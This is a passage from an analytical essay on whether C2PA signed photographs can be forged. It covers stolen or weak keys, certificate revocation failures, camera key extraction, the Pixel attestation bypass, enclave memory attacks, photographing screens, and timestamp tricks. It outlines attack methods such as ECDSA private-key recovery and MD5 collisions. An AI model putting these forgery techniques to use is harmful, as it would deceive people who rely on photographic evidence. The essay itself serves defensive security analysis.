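A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs could therefore break a 1,024-bit key in about a month. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's own warning that many organisations with large GPU fleets can now threaten keys of that length. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind made 1,024-bit keys even easier to attack, though 2,048-bit keys remain secure. C2PA requires at least 2,048 bits, so these records don't endanger its RSA signatures.

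A forger doesn't always need the private key. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) describes an attack that forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without recovering it, using 1,380 years of processor time. The attack works only on signatures without padding, so it doesn't work on C2PA's RSA signatures, which are padded.

The danger is mainly to old signatures. The web abandoned 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, but archives may still hold documents signed with them. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) factored the 512-bit root keys of E-Certify, a defunct Canadian authority that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. Anyone who has those private keys can issue new certificates dated 1999 with valid signatures.

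Some keys are weak from the start. Schneier's *Compromised TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 engineers found eight certificates of the Indian authority eMudhra with the private keys 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, when the keys should have been numbers of up to 116 digits. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates*, an attacker could use the keys to impersonate any web domain, and billions of older devices and programs may remain vulnerable after the fixes.

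### An undisclosed weakness

A more serious problem emerged in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The companies are withholding the details and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers.

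Neither company has named the affected schemes. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Google has announced that Chrome will show a full-page warning from March 2027 for websites that depend on an authority signing with P-256, but it didn't explain the choice (Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*). Valsorda's inference seems reasonable but remains unconfirmed.

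P-256 is one of the curves that C2PA permits. If Valsorda is right, a forger may eventually be able to calculate a camera's private key from the certificate attached to any of its photographs. The forger would not need to touch the camera, so its owner would have no theft to notice. Revoking certificates one by one would not work, because every key of that type would be exposed. C2PA would have to withdraw the whole scheme and decide what to do about the genuine photographs signed with it.

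Apple is better placed with its final signature on a reference image, which pairs RSA with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA. Anthropic's researchers recently found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics ML-DSA uses, but in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judges the attack far from practical. They recommend combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, as Apple has done, and designing systems so that their operators can replace a scheme quickly.

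### Certificates that anyone can make

Most forgers have neither a stolen key nor a large number of GPUs, but they can still make their own certificates. Soon after Leica released its first C2PA camera in 2023, a hobbyist made a certificate in the name "Leica Camera AG". The hobbyist used it with a free C2PA tool to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, copying the metadata from a real Leica photograph. Adobe's Verify website attributed the picture to Leica and showed the company's red logo beside it.

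The hobbyist had broken no cryptography. The website had apparently checked the name in the certificate but not who had issued it. Trust lists exist to catch this trick, and by the time Nemecek and colleagues submitted their self-signed images, the same website showed users a warning that the issuer was unrecognised.

The remedy depends on the validator using the list, on people noticing the warning, and on the list itself being trustworthy. Ellison and Schneier observed that an attacker who can add a root key to someone's computer can issue certificates that the computer will treat exactly like genuine ones. A trust list also doesn't help when a listed authority makes the mistake, as happened with DigiNotar.

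### Two ways to announce a revocation

When an authority learns that someone has misused a key, it has to tell everybody who might rely on the key's certificate. It can publish a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, which validators download from time to time. Or it can run a server that reports the status of individual certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A validator sends the certificate's serial number, and the server returns a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

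Revocation lists can be long, and a validator's copy goes out of date between downloads. OCSP answers are short and usually fresher, but the validator needs a connection, and the certificate authority learns which certificate someone is checking, from what address and when. Fox-IT could count the Iranians affected by DigiNotar's false certificate because their browsers had asked DigiNotar's server about it. A hostile government could use similar records to find out who was looking at an activist's photographs. With a phone like the Pixel 10, which uses a different key for each picture, a query could identify the exact photograph.

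According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA made revocation checks optional because of this concern. It allows them only through OCSP, not published lists. The researchers argue that lists would protect privacy better, because someone who downloads a complete list doesn't reveal which certificate they are checking. This seems right. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, shut down its OCSP service in 2025 for privacy reasons and now relies on lists.

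C2PA lets a signer request the certificate's status when signing and store the response in the manifest, so viewers don't have to request it themselves. But the stored response can't reflect a theft of the key that the owner discovers a month later. A thief can also request a response, and the server will return "good" until somebody reports the theft.

Another approach is to make certificates expire so quickly that revocation hardly matters. Sigstore, the signing service involved in the TanStack attack, issues certificates that last about ten minutes. However, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker turn one stolen token into permanent signing access.

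### When nobody knows the date of the theft

Revoking a key also means deciding what to do with everything it has already signed. In 2000, Ellison and Schneier asked whether a revocation could apply to past signatures, and whether a secure service had dated those signatures so that people could tell the good ones from the suspect ones.

Suppose Lumen discovers forgeries on 1 October 2026 and can show that the key was still safe on 1 April. It doesn't know when in those six months the theft happened.

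| Photograph | What a careful verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp of 3 March | The owner still had sole control of the key, so the signature remains good |
| Trusted timestamp of 10 June | The owner or the thief could have made the signature |
| No timestamp, but the camera's clock reads 3 March | The thief could have made the signature at any time after the theft, because a thief can choose the clock reading |

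The timestamp works here because a thief who has the camera's key still can't issue timestamps. If Lumen had no evidence that the key was safe on any particular date, every signature since the camera left the factory would be in doubt, with or without a timestamp. The timestamp authority's key can also weaken with age, so an archive may have to renew its timestamps.

If the photographer took 1,000 genuine pictures between April and October and the thief signed ten forgeries, rejecting everything from that period removes the forgeries but also the 1,000 genuine pictures. A later cut-off date keeps some of the genuine pictures but may let forgeries through. A photographer whose pictures are evidence of something might therefore reasonably hesitate to report a theft.

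### After Nikon revoked its certificates

Nikon's case is the best test so far of revocation under C2PA, although the company didn't lose a key. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack used a fault in the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6 III to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken, including an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after releasing the software responsible, and suspended its signing service. Later that month it emailed customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, which meant that honest photographers lost their proof too. In the email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, Nikon warned that the credentials on customers' existing photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

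Even then, an owner who kept the camera offline could go on signing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera deletes its certificate only when it next connects to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon also switched off its own verification website for all its cameras, but heise online's *Photo news* noted that other websites continued to accept the forgeries.

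C2PA's software toolkit could already check for revocation, but the available validators didn't do so by default. When users forced the check, Horshack's forgeries failed validation. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

The image on which Adobe's Inspect tool and Verifieddit disagreed was one of Horshack's forgeries. Adobe's tool still accepted it more than six months after the revocation, according to the April 2026 summary by Golaszewski and colleagues. They date the revocation to November 2025, less than six months before their summary, so they may have been counting from Nikon's September notice. Verifieddit didn't mention the revocation either, so it may have rejected the image for an unrelated reason. A website operator or editor who relied on Adobe's verdict would have had no sign that Nikon had revoked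 the certificate months earlier.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

Most signatures probably come from the party named in the certificate. But people who want to deceive seek out stolen keys, so even a low rate of key theft can matter a great deal for disputed pictures.

Suppose 100,000 cameras each sign 1,000 genuine photographs a year, and thieves steal the keys of 100 cameras and sign 1,000 forgeries with each key over six months. Only about 0.1% of all signed pictures are then forgeries. But if people dispute one in 10,000 of the genuine pictures and one in ten of the forgeries, there are 10,000 disputed pictures of each kind, so a disputed picture is as likely to be forged as genuine, even though it is signed. If validators rejected each stolen key within a day of the theft, and the thieves kept signing at the same rate until then, forgeries would make up only about 0.5% of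 the disputed pictures.

That window can last for weeks or months. The attackers behind Stuxnet signed their first driver with Realtek's key about six months before its certificate was revoked. The false Google certificate lasted seven weeks, and nobody noticed the altered SolarWinds updates for about nine months. These cases may exaggerate the danger to cameras, because they involve software and websites, where a forged signature can be worth far more than on a photograph. They are also well known because they were severe, so they may not be typical.

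One part of the window, the time validators take to report a revocation, is easy to test. C2PA could issue a test certificate, sign some pictures with it, revoke it and submit the pictures to every certified validator each day until all reported the revocation. If that took a day or two, critics would have to drop one of their strongest objections. If some validators still accepted the pictures after six months, as Adobe's tool did with the Nikon forgery, people would have little reason to rely on a signature in a serious dispute without checking the certificate's status themselves.

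How long thefts go unnoticed is harder to measure, because known cases exclude thefts that nobody has discovered. After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers pushed certificate authorities to record website certificates in public logs, where a company can look for certificates it never requested. A similar log of C2PA certificates could expose misissued ones. To expose a stolen key, the log would have to record individual signatures, so that a camera's owner could spot unfamiliar entries. A newsroom might accept this, but for a photographer in danger it would create a public record of when the camera was in use.

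## Whether signing hardware signs only what the lens saw

The attackers behind Stuxnet had to steal Realtek's signing key from the company, but someone who wants a Lumen signature on a fake flood image can buy an L1, a working camera with the key inside. They can then spend months working on the camera with whatever tools they can afford. Games-console makers have the same problem, because they also sell devices containing secrets that some customers want to extract.

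Most security advice assumes that a key's owner suffers if someone misuses the key. A bank customer whose key leaks can lose money, so they will usually install updates and report anything odd. But a dishonest photographer has good reason to refuse updates, keep the camera offline and tell nobody about a fault.

The forger can also choose which camera to attack. Suppose a trust list covers 20 camera models, and each has a 90% chance of withstanding a determined attacker. If the models fail independently, the chance that all 20 withstand attack is about 12% (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). An editor can learn to distrust a broken model only after somebody reports it.

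### Keys read out of the camera

In the 2000s, Canon and Nikon built verification systems into their better cameras for customers such as police forces, insurers and news agencies, including the Associated Press, which used Canon's. The Russian security company ElcomSoft broke both systems.

Canon's cameras attached an HMAC, a hash computed from a file and a secret key. Like a digital signature, it can be used to detect changes to the file, but the same key is used to create and check it, so anyone who can read the key can also forge HMACs. That is presumably why Canon put the checking function on a smart card.

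In the second version of Canon's system, the secret was 256 bits long, far too long to guess. But all cameras of the same model shared the same secret and held it in ordinary memory in a usable form. Dmitry Sklyarov of ElcomSoft extracted the secrets of ten models, Computerworld reported, and then broke the third version too. ElcomSoft published a picture of an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon, which Canon's software accepted as unaltered. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) asks how anyone could know that others had not been making such fakes for years.

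Nikon used real signatures, with 1,024-bit RSA keys, but Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, describes how ElcomSoft extracted the private key from a camera and signed manipulated pictures that Nikon's software accepted as genuine. All nine current models with the feature were affected. ElcomSoft contacted Nikon's offices in the United States, Europe and Japan, and says it received only a standard customer-support message.

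Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, called Canon's system "just as bad" and recalled an earlier proposal to limit the damage from a stolen key with a hash chain, in which each signed record includes the hash of the one before. Once an outsider holds a record, even a thief with the key can't insert a forged picture before it. The chain doesn't prevent forgeries at the end of the sequence, where a camera's owner can add one at any time.

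Canon's system had passed an official security evaluation. It received a certificate in August 2007 at the second-lowest of seven levels, according to IPA, the Japanese agency that runs the certification scheme. IPA revoked the certificate in July 2011, seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement.

Sklyarov suggested that Canon's future cameras do the calculation inside a separate cryptographic chip that never exposes the secret, and that Canon stop them from running anyone else's code. Google's Pixel phones now follow the first suggestion closely, but the second has turned out to be much harder.

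### An imported picture with a camera's signature

A camera can also sign a false picture while running the manufacturer's unmodified software. Nikon (2025) announced that a C2PA feature on the Z6III would let users prove "that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Adam Horshack found a way around the feature within about a week.

The fault was in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one JPEG and lets the photographer use a raw file from the memory card as the first frame. Horshack explained in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) that the camera accepted any valid Z6III raw file, including one from a different camera, and signed the blended result as its own photograph. If the new exposure added nothing visible, the signed JPEG was a copy of the imported picture.

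Horshack first did this with a photograph from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate. A few weeks later, Horshack gave a more serious demonstration by writing software that stores any digital image in Nikon's raw format and using it to get a signature on the AI-generated pug. The pug has a strange tint, which Horshack attributes in the Nikon Rumors report to a hurried colour conversion that could be improved.

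Horshack called the multiple-exposure mode a "soft target" and did not attack the cryptography. Nikon had apparently seen the general danger, because it stated in a footnote to its announcement that the camera does not add provenance data to pictures edited in the camera. Blending in an old file is much like editing, but the rule somehow did not cover the multiple-exposure mode.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggests that the camera could refuse unsigned files in this mode or stop signing multiple exposures. Not signing them seems safer, because the camera wouldn't have to check imported files. The camera could also record the imported file as an ingredient, as C2PA editing programs do, so that viewers would know part of the picture came from elsewhere.

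Either change would fix one vulnerability, but any feature that brings in pixels from a card, a cable or a network could contain a similar fault, and modern cameras have many such features. Nikon revoked the certificates, and its authenticity service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

### What attestation reports about a Pixel

Google tried to guard against both kinds of failure on the Pixel 10. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain how the phone gets permission to sign:

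1. The Titan M2, a separate security chip known as a secure element, generates a pair of keys. It never releases the private one.
2. The phone sends Google's certification authority an attestation, which is a signed report from its hardware about the state of the phone and the new key.
3. If the report is satisfactory, the authority issues a certificate for the public key.
4. The chip uses the private key to sign one picture. The next picture needs a new key and a new certificate.

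Google's Android documentation, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, tells developers to check that the report's own certificates lead to Google's root and that none of the keys in that chain has been revoked. An authority that makes both checks can be confident that a real phone's hardware produced the report.

C2PA's certification programme gave the Pixel Camera app Assurance Level 2, the highest level then defined. According to Lynch and Hanna, only Android could support a mobile app at that level. They also acknowledged that every claim depends on an intact app and operating system, and that both need the latest security patches.

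*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid credential that describes it as a photograph from the Pixel Camera app. Buchanan, a security researcher, chose the Pixel because of its high rating. A forged video also received YouTube's "captured with a camera" label.

The attack requires root, meaning full control of the operating system. An owner can get it by unlocking the bootloader, the program that starts the phone, and installing a modified system. The attestation shows this, and Google then refuses to issue a certificate. But an owner can also start the phone normally and then get root through a security flaw. The attestation then looks the same as it did before the owner took control.

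| What Google's authority can check | What the report shows after an attacker has used a flaw to take control |
|---|---|
| Is the bootloader locked? | Yes, because the attacker never unlocked it |
| Did the phone start with the manufacturer's system? | Yes, because the attack came later |
| Which security update does it have? | The one it started with, possibly the latest |
| Which app asked for the key? | The Pixel Camera app, which the attacker can impersonate |
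| Is the key inside the security chip? | Yes |

All of these answers can be accurate, but the report mostly describes how the phone started, and the authority wants to know whether trustworthy software controls it now. A report can also come from the wrong phone. Le Guevel (2026) shows that a compromised phone can pass the request to a clean one and return the clean phone's attestation as its own.

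### Why protecting the key was not enough

The Titan M2 chip kept the Pixel's private key safe, as Google had promised, and Buchanan never extracted it. But with root access, Buchanan could make the chip sign any data.

The chip signs whatever bytes the operating system sends it. It cannot distinguish the hash of a manifest for a real flood from the hash of one for an AI-generated flood, because both are 256 bits with no visible pattern. Android limits which app can use which key, but anyone with root access can impersonate any app. Ellison and Schneier warned of this weakness in 2000.

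To control the key's use, the designer has to keep the picture out of the operating system's reach until it is signed. Apple's sensor does this by signing the pixels before the phone receives them. A group at ETH Zurich has proposed a sensor chip that also signs at the moment of capture, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). Lynch and Hanna wrote that Google was working with C2PA on future assurance levels with protection deeper in the hardware.

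### Google's response and the prospects for a fix

Buchanan says the relevant companies had at least 90 days' notice. On the day of publication, Google apparently removed the label from the forged YouTube video, and Buchanan linked to another one. Google does not appear to have published a reply or announced a fix. In an October follow-up, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026), Buchanan still treated Pixel camera signatures as forgeable.

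Google can patch flaws in its software, and its certificate authority can then refuse certificates to phones without the patch. This helps only if the patch exists before the attack spreads. When Buchanan published, a public exploit already worked on fully updated Pixels. Governments and forensics companies also keep private collections of exploits, and some of these organizations may have strong reasons to forge a photograph.

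Buchanan's first forgery used a cheap hardware attack that causes errors in the phone's memory. Updates generally can't remove a hardware weakness, but they can sometimes block one way of exploiting it. The attack worked on an inexpensive Samsung phone until an update switched on an extra layer of protection. Buchanan's claim that C2PA on Android is broken beyond realistic repair is therefore fair for many phones already in use, but probably too strong for future ones.

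The evidence is also incomplete for the newest phones. Buchanan reports testing the public software exploit on the Pixel 8a and 9a, while Google's security description concerns the Pixel 10, which has a newer processor. The Pixel 10's chip would be just as unable to check whether what it signs is genuine, but a forger still has to find a flaw that gives control of the phone.

Google's privacy measures make it harder to limit the damage from a phone that signs forgeries. Each picture has its own certificate, and Google promises that it cannot link them, so revoking one forgery's certificate does not revoke those of the phone's other forgeries.

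Very few people would take control of a phone to sign a fake, so signatures could still deter most casual deceivers, who may not even remove the visible watermark from an AI image. But one person with a compromised phone could run a website that signs pictures for paying customers, who would need no technical skill. A cheap service could greatly raise the share of deceivers who can sign fakes, which would make every signature weaker evidence that a picture is real.

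### Attestation when the attacker holds the machine

Young and colleagues call secure enclaves in the device "essential" for trusting the provenance of what it records. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its data hidden even from the operating system. Enclaves can also produce attestations, which cloud companies use to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a program.

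In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. Each attack used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory:

- Battering RAM, from a team that included KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing about $50. The board behaves normally during startup checks and later redirects the processor to different memory locations. On AMD machines, a system with a back door could pass attestation.
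- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded encrypted data on its way to memory and recovered an Intel machine's attestation key. The equipment cost less than $1,000.
- TEE.fail, from a team at the same universities, extended the approach to newer memory and to more recent enclaves from both companies.

The recording attacks work because the memory encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who sees a repeated result knows that the data has repeated, and can gradually work out values that should be secret. One of these is enough to expose an elliptic-curve signing key. Each such signature uses a fresh secret number k, and anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d:

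```
d = (s × k − h) / r   mod n
```

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed data and n is a public constant. The attacker already knows all four. With d, the attacker can sign an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist, and the mathematical check will pass.

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a locked data centre, where a customer can expect guards and cameras to keep strangers away from the memory, but it wouldn't be for a Lumen L1, because the person holding it may be the attacker. This difference supports Young and colleagues' decision to rank signing in the cloud above signing on a device.

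These attacks show that an attestation can be false even when its signature is valid, and that the equipment to falsify one can cost less than a good lens. They don't show that a particular camera is insecure. A security chip such as the Titan M2 has its own internal memory, so an attacker can't simply put a board between the chip and the memory holding its keys.

### Photographing a screen

Even if Lumen solves all of these problems, a forger can still display an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor and photograph it with an L1. In this attack, called recapture, the key is safe, the software is intact, and the camera signs exactly what the lens saw. Signing inside the sensor does not prevent this, so calling the ETH Zurich design "foolproof" overstates its security.

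Before Apple's launch, Buchanan expected Apple's control over hardware and software to push attackers towards optical tricks like this one. YouTube acknowledges the risk, which it calls "air-gapping", on the help page for its "captured with a camera" label, and predicts that camera makers will keep developing ways to detect it.

Recaptured pictures often show signs of recapture. The screen's grid of pixels can interfere with the sensor's grid and produce wavy bands called moiré. Colours may shift, and edges may look softer because the picture has passed through two cameras. In 2015, Thongkamwitoon, Muammar and Dragotti of Imperial College London tested a detector that examines the edges. They had assembled more than 2,500 high-quality recaptures, using camera settings that avoided moiré. The detector correctly identified over 99% of the recaptures and 94% of the ordinary photographs.

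Even at those rates, most flagged pictures would be genuine if recaptures were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are recaptures. At 99% and 94%, the detector catches 99 of them but also flags 6% of the genuine photographs, or 594, so only about one flagged picture in seven is a recapture. A camera that didn't sign flagged pictures would leave hundreds of genuine photographs unsigned, and some of the photographers couldn't go back and try again.

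A forger can try again as often as they like. If each recapture had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Attempts with the same screen and camera aren't independent, so the real figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because the forger can change the brightness, angle or distance after each failure and keep whatever works. The detector's rates come from a fixed collection of pictures that nobody adjusted after a failed attempt. The rates are also more than a decade old, and screens have improved since.

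### Checking for depth

Besides examining the picture, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* measures the scene at capture, recording information that can help establish whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. This addresses recapture more directly than Friedman's focusing distance, which a forger could defeat by photographing a large screen from far away. As of December 2026, the system covers still photographs but not video, and Sony gives no error rates for it.

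There are several ways to measure depth. One is to compare the view through one side of the lens with the view through the other, as many autofocus systems do. Nearby objects shift more between the two views than distant ones. For objects at distances Z1 and Z2, the difference in shift on the sensor is approximately

```
difference = f × b × (1/Z1 − 1/Z2)
```

where f is the focal length and b is the distance between the two viewpoints. Take a 50 mm lens with viewpoints 12 mm apart and a sensor whose pixels are 6 micrometres wide. A railing 3 metres away and the end of the pier 30 metres away differ by 180 micrometres, or 30 pixels, which is easy to detect. Two rows of houses at 300 and 600 metres differ by only 1 micrometre, a sixth of a pixel. To a check of this kind, a genuine view of a distant flood can look almost as flat as a monitor.

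A manufacturer then has to decide what to do with pictures that lack measurable depth. Rejecting them would exclude many landscapes and photographs of documents, paintings and walls, but accepting them would help a forger who photographs a large, distant screen. The camera could instead report that the depth check was inconclusive and let an editor decide how much that matters.

A forger can also add depth by photographing a scale model of a pier or an image projected onto shaped surfaces. Either takes more work than photographing a laptop screen, so the depth check should stop casual recapture even if it doesn't stop a well-funded forger.

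None of this helps identify a staged scene. A photo of the hosed-down pier has correct depth and sharp edges, and there is no screen to detect. A better sensor would only record the staged flood more accurately. Sony acknowledges in a footnote that its reports do not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

### Tests that would show whether a design holds

A security certificate would be weak evidence that a camera signs only what its lens saw, since Canon's system and the Pixel Camera app both had one. Tests by independent researchers would be stronger evidence, if they bought ordinary cameras from a shop, spent months trying to get a valid signature on a file they chose, and published the results whatever happened. Young and colleagues have asked C2PA to promote continuing adversarial testing of its specifications and products.

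| What the researchers try | What would count in the design's favour |
|---|---|
| Extract the private keys from several cameras | They fail, or each key they extract works for only one camera |
| Bring in pictures by every route except the lens, such as the memory card, a cable or the sensor's own connection | The camera refuses to sign them or records that they were imported |
| Start with full control of the operating system | They still can't get a signature on their own picture |
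| Present attestations from other devices, or with stolen attestation keys | The certification authority detects them and refuses a certificate |
| Photograph screens, prints, projections and models, adjusting the method after each failure | Few attempts succeed, and few genuine scenes fail |

The test with a compromised operating system is probably the most informative for phones, because its result doesn't depend on whether anyone has found a flaw in the current version. Researchers with access to a manufacturer's development phones could run it without an exploit. The Pixel design would fail, based on Buchanan's evidence, and Apple's should pass if it works as described.

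If n independent recapture attempts all fail, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the method's success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%, which an attacker could overcome by trying repeatedly for an afternoon. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 failures without a success. Even then, the result would apply only to the screens and methods they had tried.

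A manufacturer could supplement such tests with a permanent public reward for a signed picture of a scene that was never in front of its camera, such as a flag of the company's choosing on the moon. If nobody claimed a large reward for several years, editors would have some reason to think that forgery was expensive. But an intelligence agency with a working method would probably not claim it.

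## What a timestamp shows about when something happened

A photograph can be much older than its trusted timestamp. Someone who finds a 2015 picture of a flood can get an accurate token for it today. For a genuine photograph, the event happens first, then the camera captures it, then the timestamp authority receives the hash. The token gives a latest possible time for all three, but the gaps between them could be seconds or decades. The 2015 video of the Tianjin explosion could have had a valid token from March 2026, a date consistent with its false caption about the war in Iran.

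When Haber and Stornetta proposed digital timestamps in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), they wrote that if any time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is only evidence that nobody has back-dated the document.

### Linking each timestamp to the one before

Haber and Stornetta, who worked at the telephone research company Bellcore, modeled digital timestamping on the laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, and scientists leave none blank, so it is hard to add an entry later. Their first workable digital design was a service that adds the time to a document's hash and signs both, which is essentially what timestamp authorities do now. But nothing in that design stops the service from signing a false time. *MoPS* (2017), a paper on long-term storage, also lists as a drawback that users have to trust the authority to put in the correct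 time.

Their solution was to make each certificate depend on the one before. In lightly simplified notation, the service answers the nth request with

```
link n         = ( time n−1, client n−1, hash n−1, H( link n−1 ) )
certificate n  = ( n, time n, client n, hash n, link n )
token n        = Sign( service's private key, certificate n )
```

where H is a hash function. Once the next request has come in, the service also tells the client who made it.

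Suppose the hash of pier.jpg is request 500. An editor who doubts the date can ask client 501 for their certificate, which should contain the hash of pier.jpg. If still in doubt, the editor can ask client 502, and so on.

To back-date a forgery to March, the service would have to fit it into a sequence of certificates that other people already hold, which would require finding different data with the same hash. It also can't post-date a document to December, because a December certificate must contain hashes that clients haven't sent yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of fake clients so long that even the most suspicious editor would give up checking before reaching the end.

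The scheme depends on some clients keeping their certificates. It also shows only that a document was stamped between its neighbours, so the dates are imprecise if the service has only two customers a week. Haber and Stornetta offered an alternative in which the document's hash selects k witnesses at random, and each signs the time. If k were 50 and half of all possible witnesses were willing to lie, a cheat would have to try about 2^50 (a million billion) different hashes to find one that selected only liars.

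A year later, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) greatly reduced the work of checking linked timestamps. The service hashes the clients' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains. It publishes that value in a newspaper, so a dishonest service would have to alter old newspapers in libraries to backdate a document. For a million documents, each client needs to keep only its document, 20 other hashes and the order in which to combine them.

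RFC 3161, the protocol C2PA uses, requires none of this, so a dishonest authority on C2PA's list could back-date a token without altering anyone else's. Nobody seems to have needed a dishonest authority so far, because it is easier to mislead people with accurate timestamps.

### Adding an earliest possible time

Bayer and colleagues wrote that a document can be shown to have been created after a given moment only if it contains something nobody could have predicted before then. Kidnappers use this method when they photograph a hostage holding the day's newspaper. A timestamp gives the latest date the document could have been created, so a document with both must have been created between the two dates.

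But an unpredictable value sets an earliest time only for content that can't be separated from it. Anyone can paste today's headline into a photograph taken last year. Haber and Stornetta proposed making timestamping part of creating the record. They imagined a telephone switch that needs data from the previous call to process the current one, then passes data from the current call to the next. This limits both how early and how late each call could have happened.

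Apple's Reference Image applies this idea to photographs. An iPhone regularly requests a token from Apple's timestamp service and keeps the most recent one. Apple says this happens every 15 minutes on average worldwide, depending on network conditions. Nobody could have produced the token before Apple issued it, so the stored token gives the earliest time the next photograph could have been taken. After the exposure, the phone requests a second token, which gives the latest possible time. Both tokens are embedded and signed with the sensor data.

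| Connection | Last token before the photograph | Photograph | First token after it | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal | 13:52 | 14:01 | 14:02 | 10 minutes |
| No signal from morning until night | 08:10 | 14:01 | 21:40 | 13 hours 30 minutes |

If Apple's hardware and timestamp service work as described, the owner can widen the window by keeping the phone offline but can't move it away from the true time. This improves on a single timestamp, especially for breaking news. It is least precise for photographers without a connection, including many in war zones. For offline photography, Google's Pixel 10 keeps its own trusted time. Buchanan is "highly sceptical" of this approach but has not tested it.

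Apple's two bounds date the exposure, but the event in the picture may be much older. If someone had played the Tianjin video on a monitor in March 2026 and photographed it in Reference mode, both bounds would have been accurate and would still have supported the false caption.

### Timestamping every possible answer

Accurate timestamps can also make a lucky or dishonest forecaster look skilled. Suppose ten yes-or-no votes will take place in May, with 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of results. Someone writes a prediction for each combination and gets a timestamp token for each on 1 May. After the last vote, they publish the prediction that came true and delete the other 1,023.

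The published document did exist on 1 May, and it is right about all ten votes. A reader may be impressed, because a single random guess has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But if 1% of forecasters use this trick and the rest make one random guess each, about 91% of the perfect predictions will come from those who used the trick.

The authority can't detect this, since it receives only hashes. With a hash tree, the forecaster needs only one timestamp. They can combine all 1,024 hashes into one value, timestamp it, and later publish the correct prediction with the ten other hashes needed to recompute that value. A careful reader could work out that the tree may contain as many as 1,023 other documents, but these might belong to strangers, as they would in the newspaper scheme.

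The same trick works with pictures. As a storm approaches, someone could generate a flood scene for each of 30 piers, timestamp them all, and publish the one for the pier that floods. That picture might well have an earlier timestamp than any genuine photograph of the flood.

The defence is to make people account for everything they stamped. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company add the hash of every document to a daily log and timestamp the log, so that an outsider could tell if a document later went missing. They thought routine stamping would be most useful for records that nobody yet has a reason to falsify, because by the time someone discovers that a memo is incriminating, it is too late to change it.

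A forecaster with a log like this would have to explain the 1,023 missing predictions, but could also keep a second log under another name. Readers therefore need to know before the event which log or hash counts. Publishing a single hash on a well-known website would settle that, provided only one document has that hash.

### Twelve predictions with one hash

In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to find out who would win. They said that, to avoid influencing voters, they would publish only the hash of their prediction and reveal the document after the election.

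They explained the trick on the same page. They had twelve PDF files that each named a different winner but all had the same hash. The names included Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey.

The hash came from MD5, an older function. Researchers had published MD5 collisions (different inputs with the same hash) in 2004. MD5 works through a file block by block, updating an internal state. If two files reach the same state and are identical from then on, they end with the same hash. Stevens and colleagues had found a way to calculate extra blocks that bring two files with different beginnings to the same state. They hid these blocks in an invisible image inside each PDF.

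Each collision merged two branches into one, so twelve files needed eleven collisions. One collision took less than two days on a PlayStation and an ordinary PC. The team first made eight files, then added four more, including one naming Al Gore, after the announcement that he had shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

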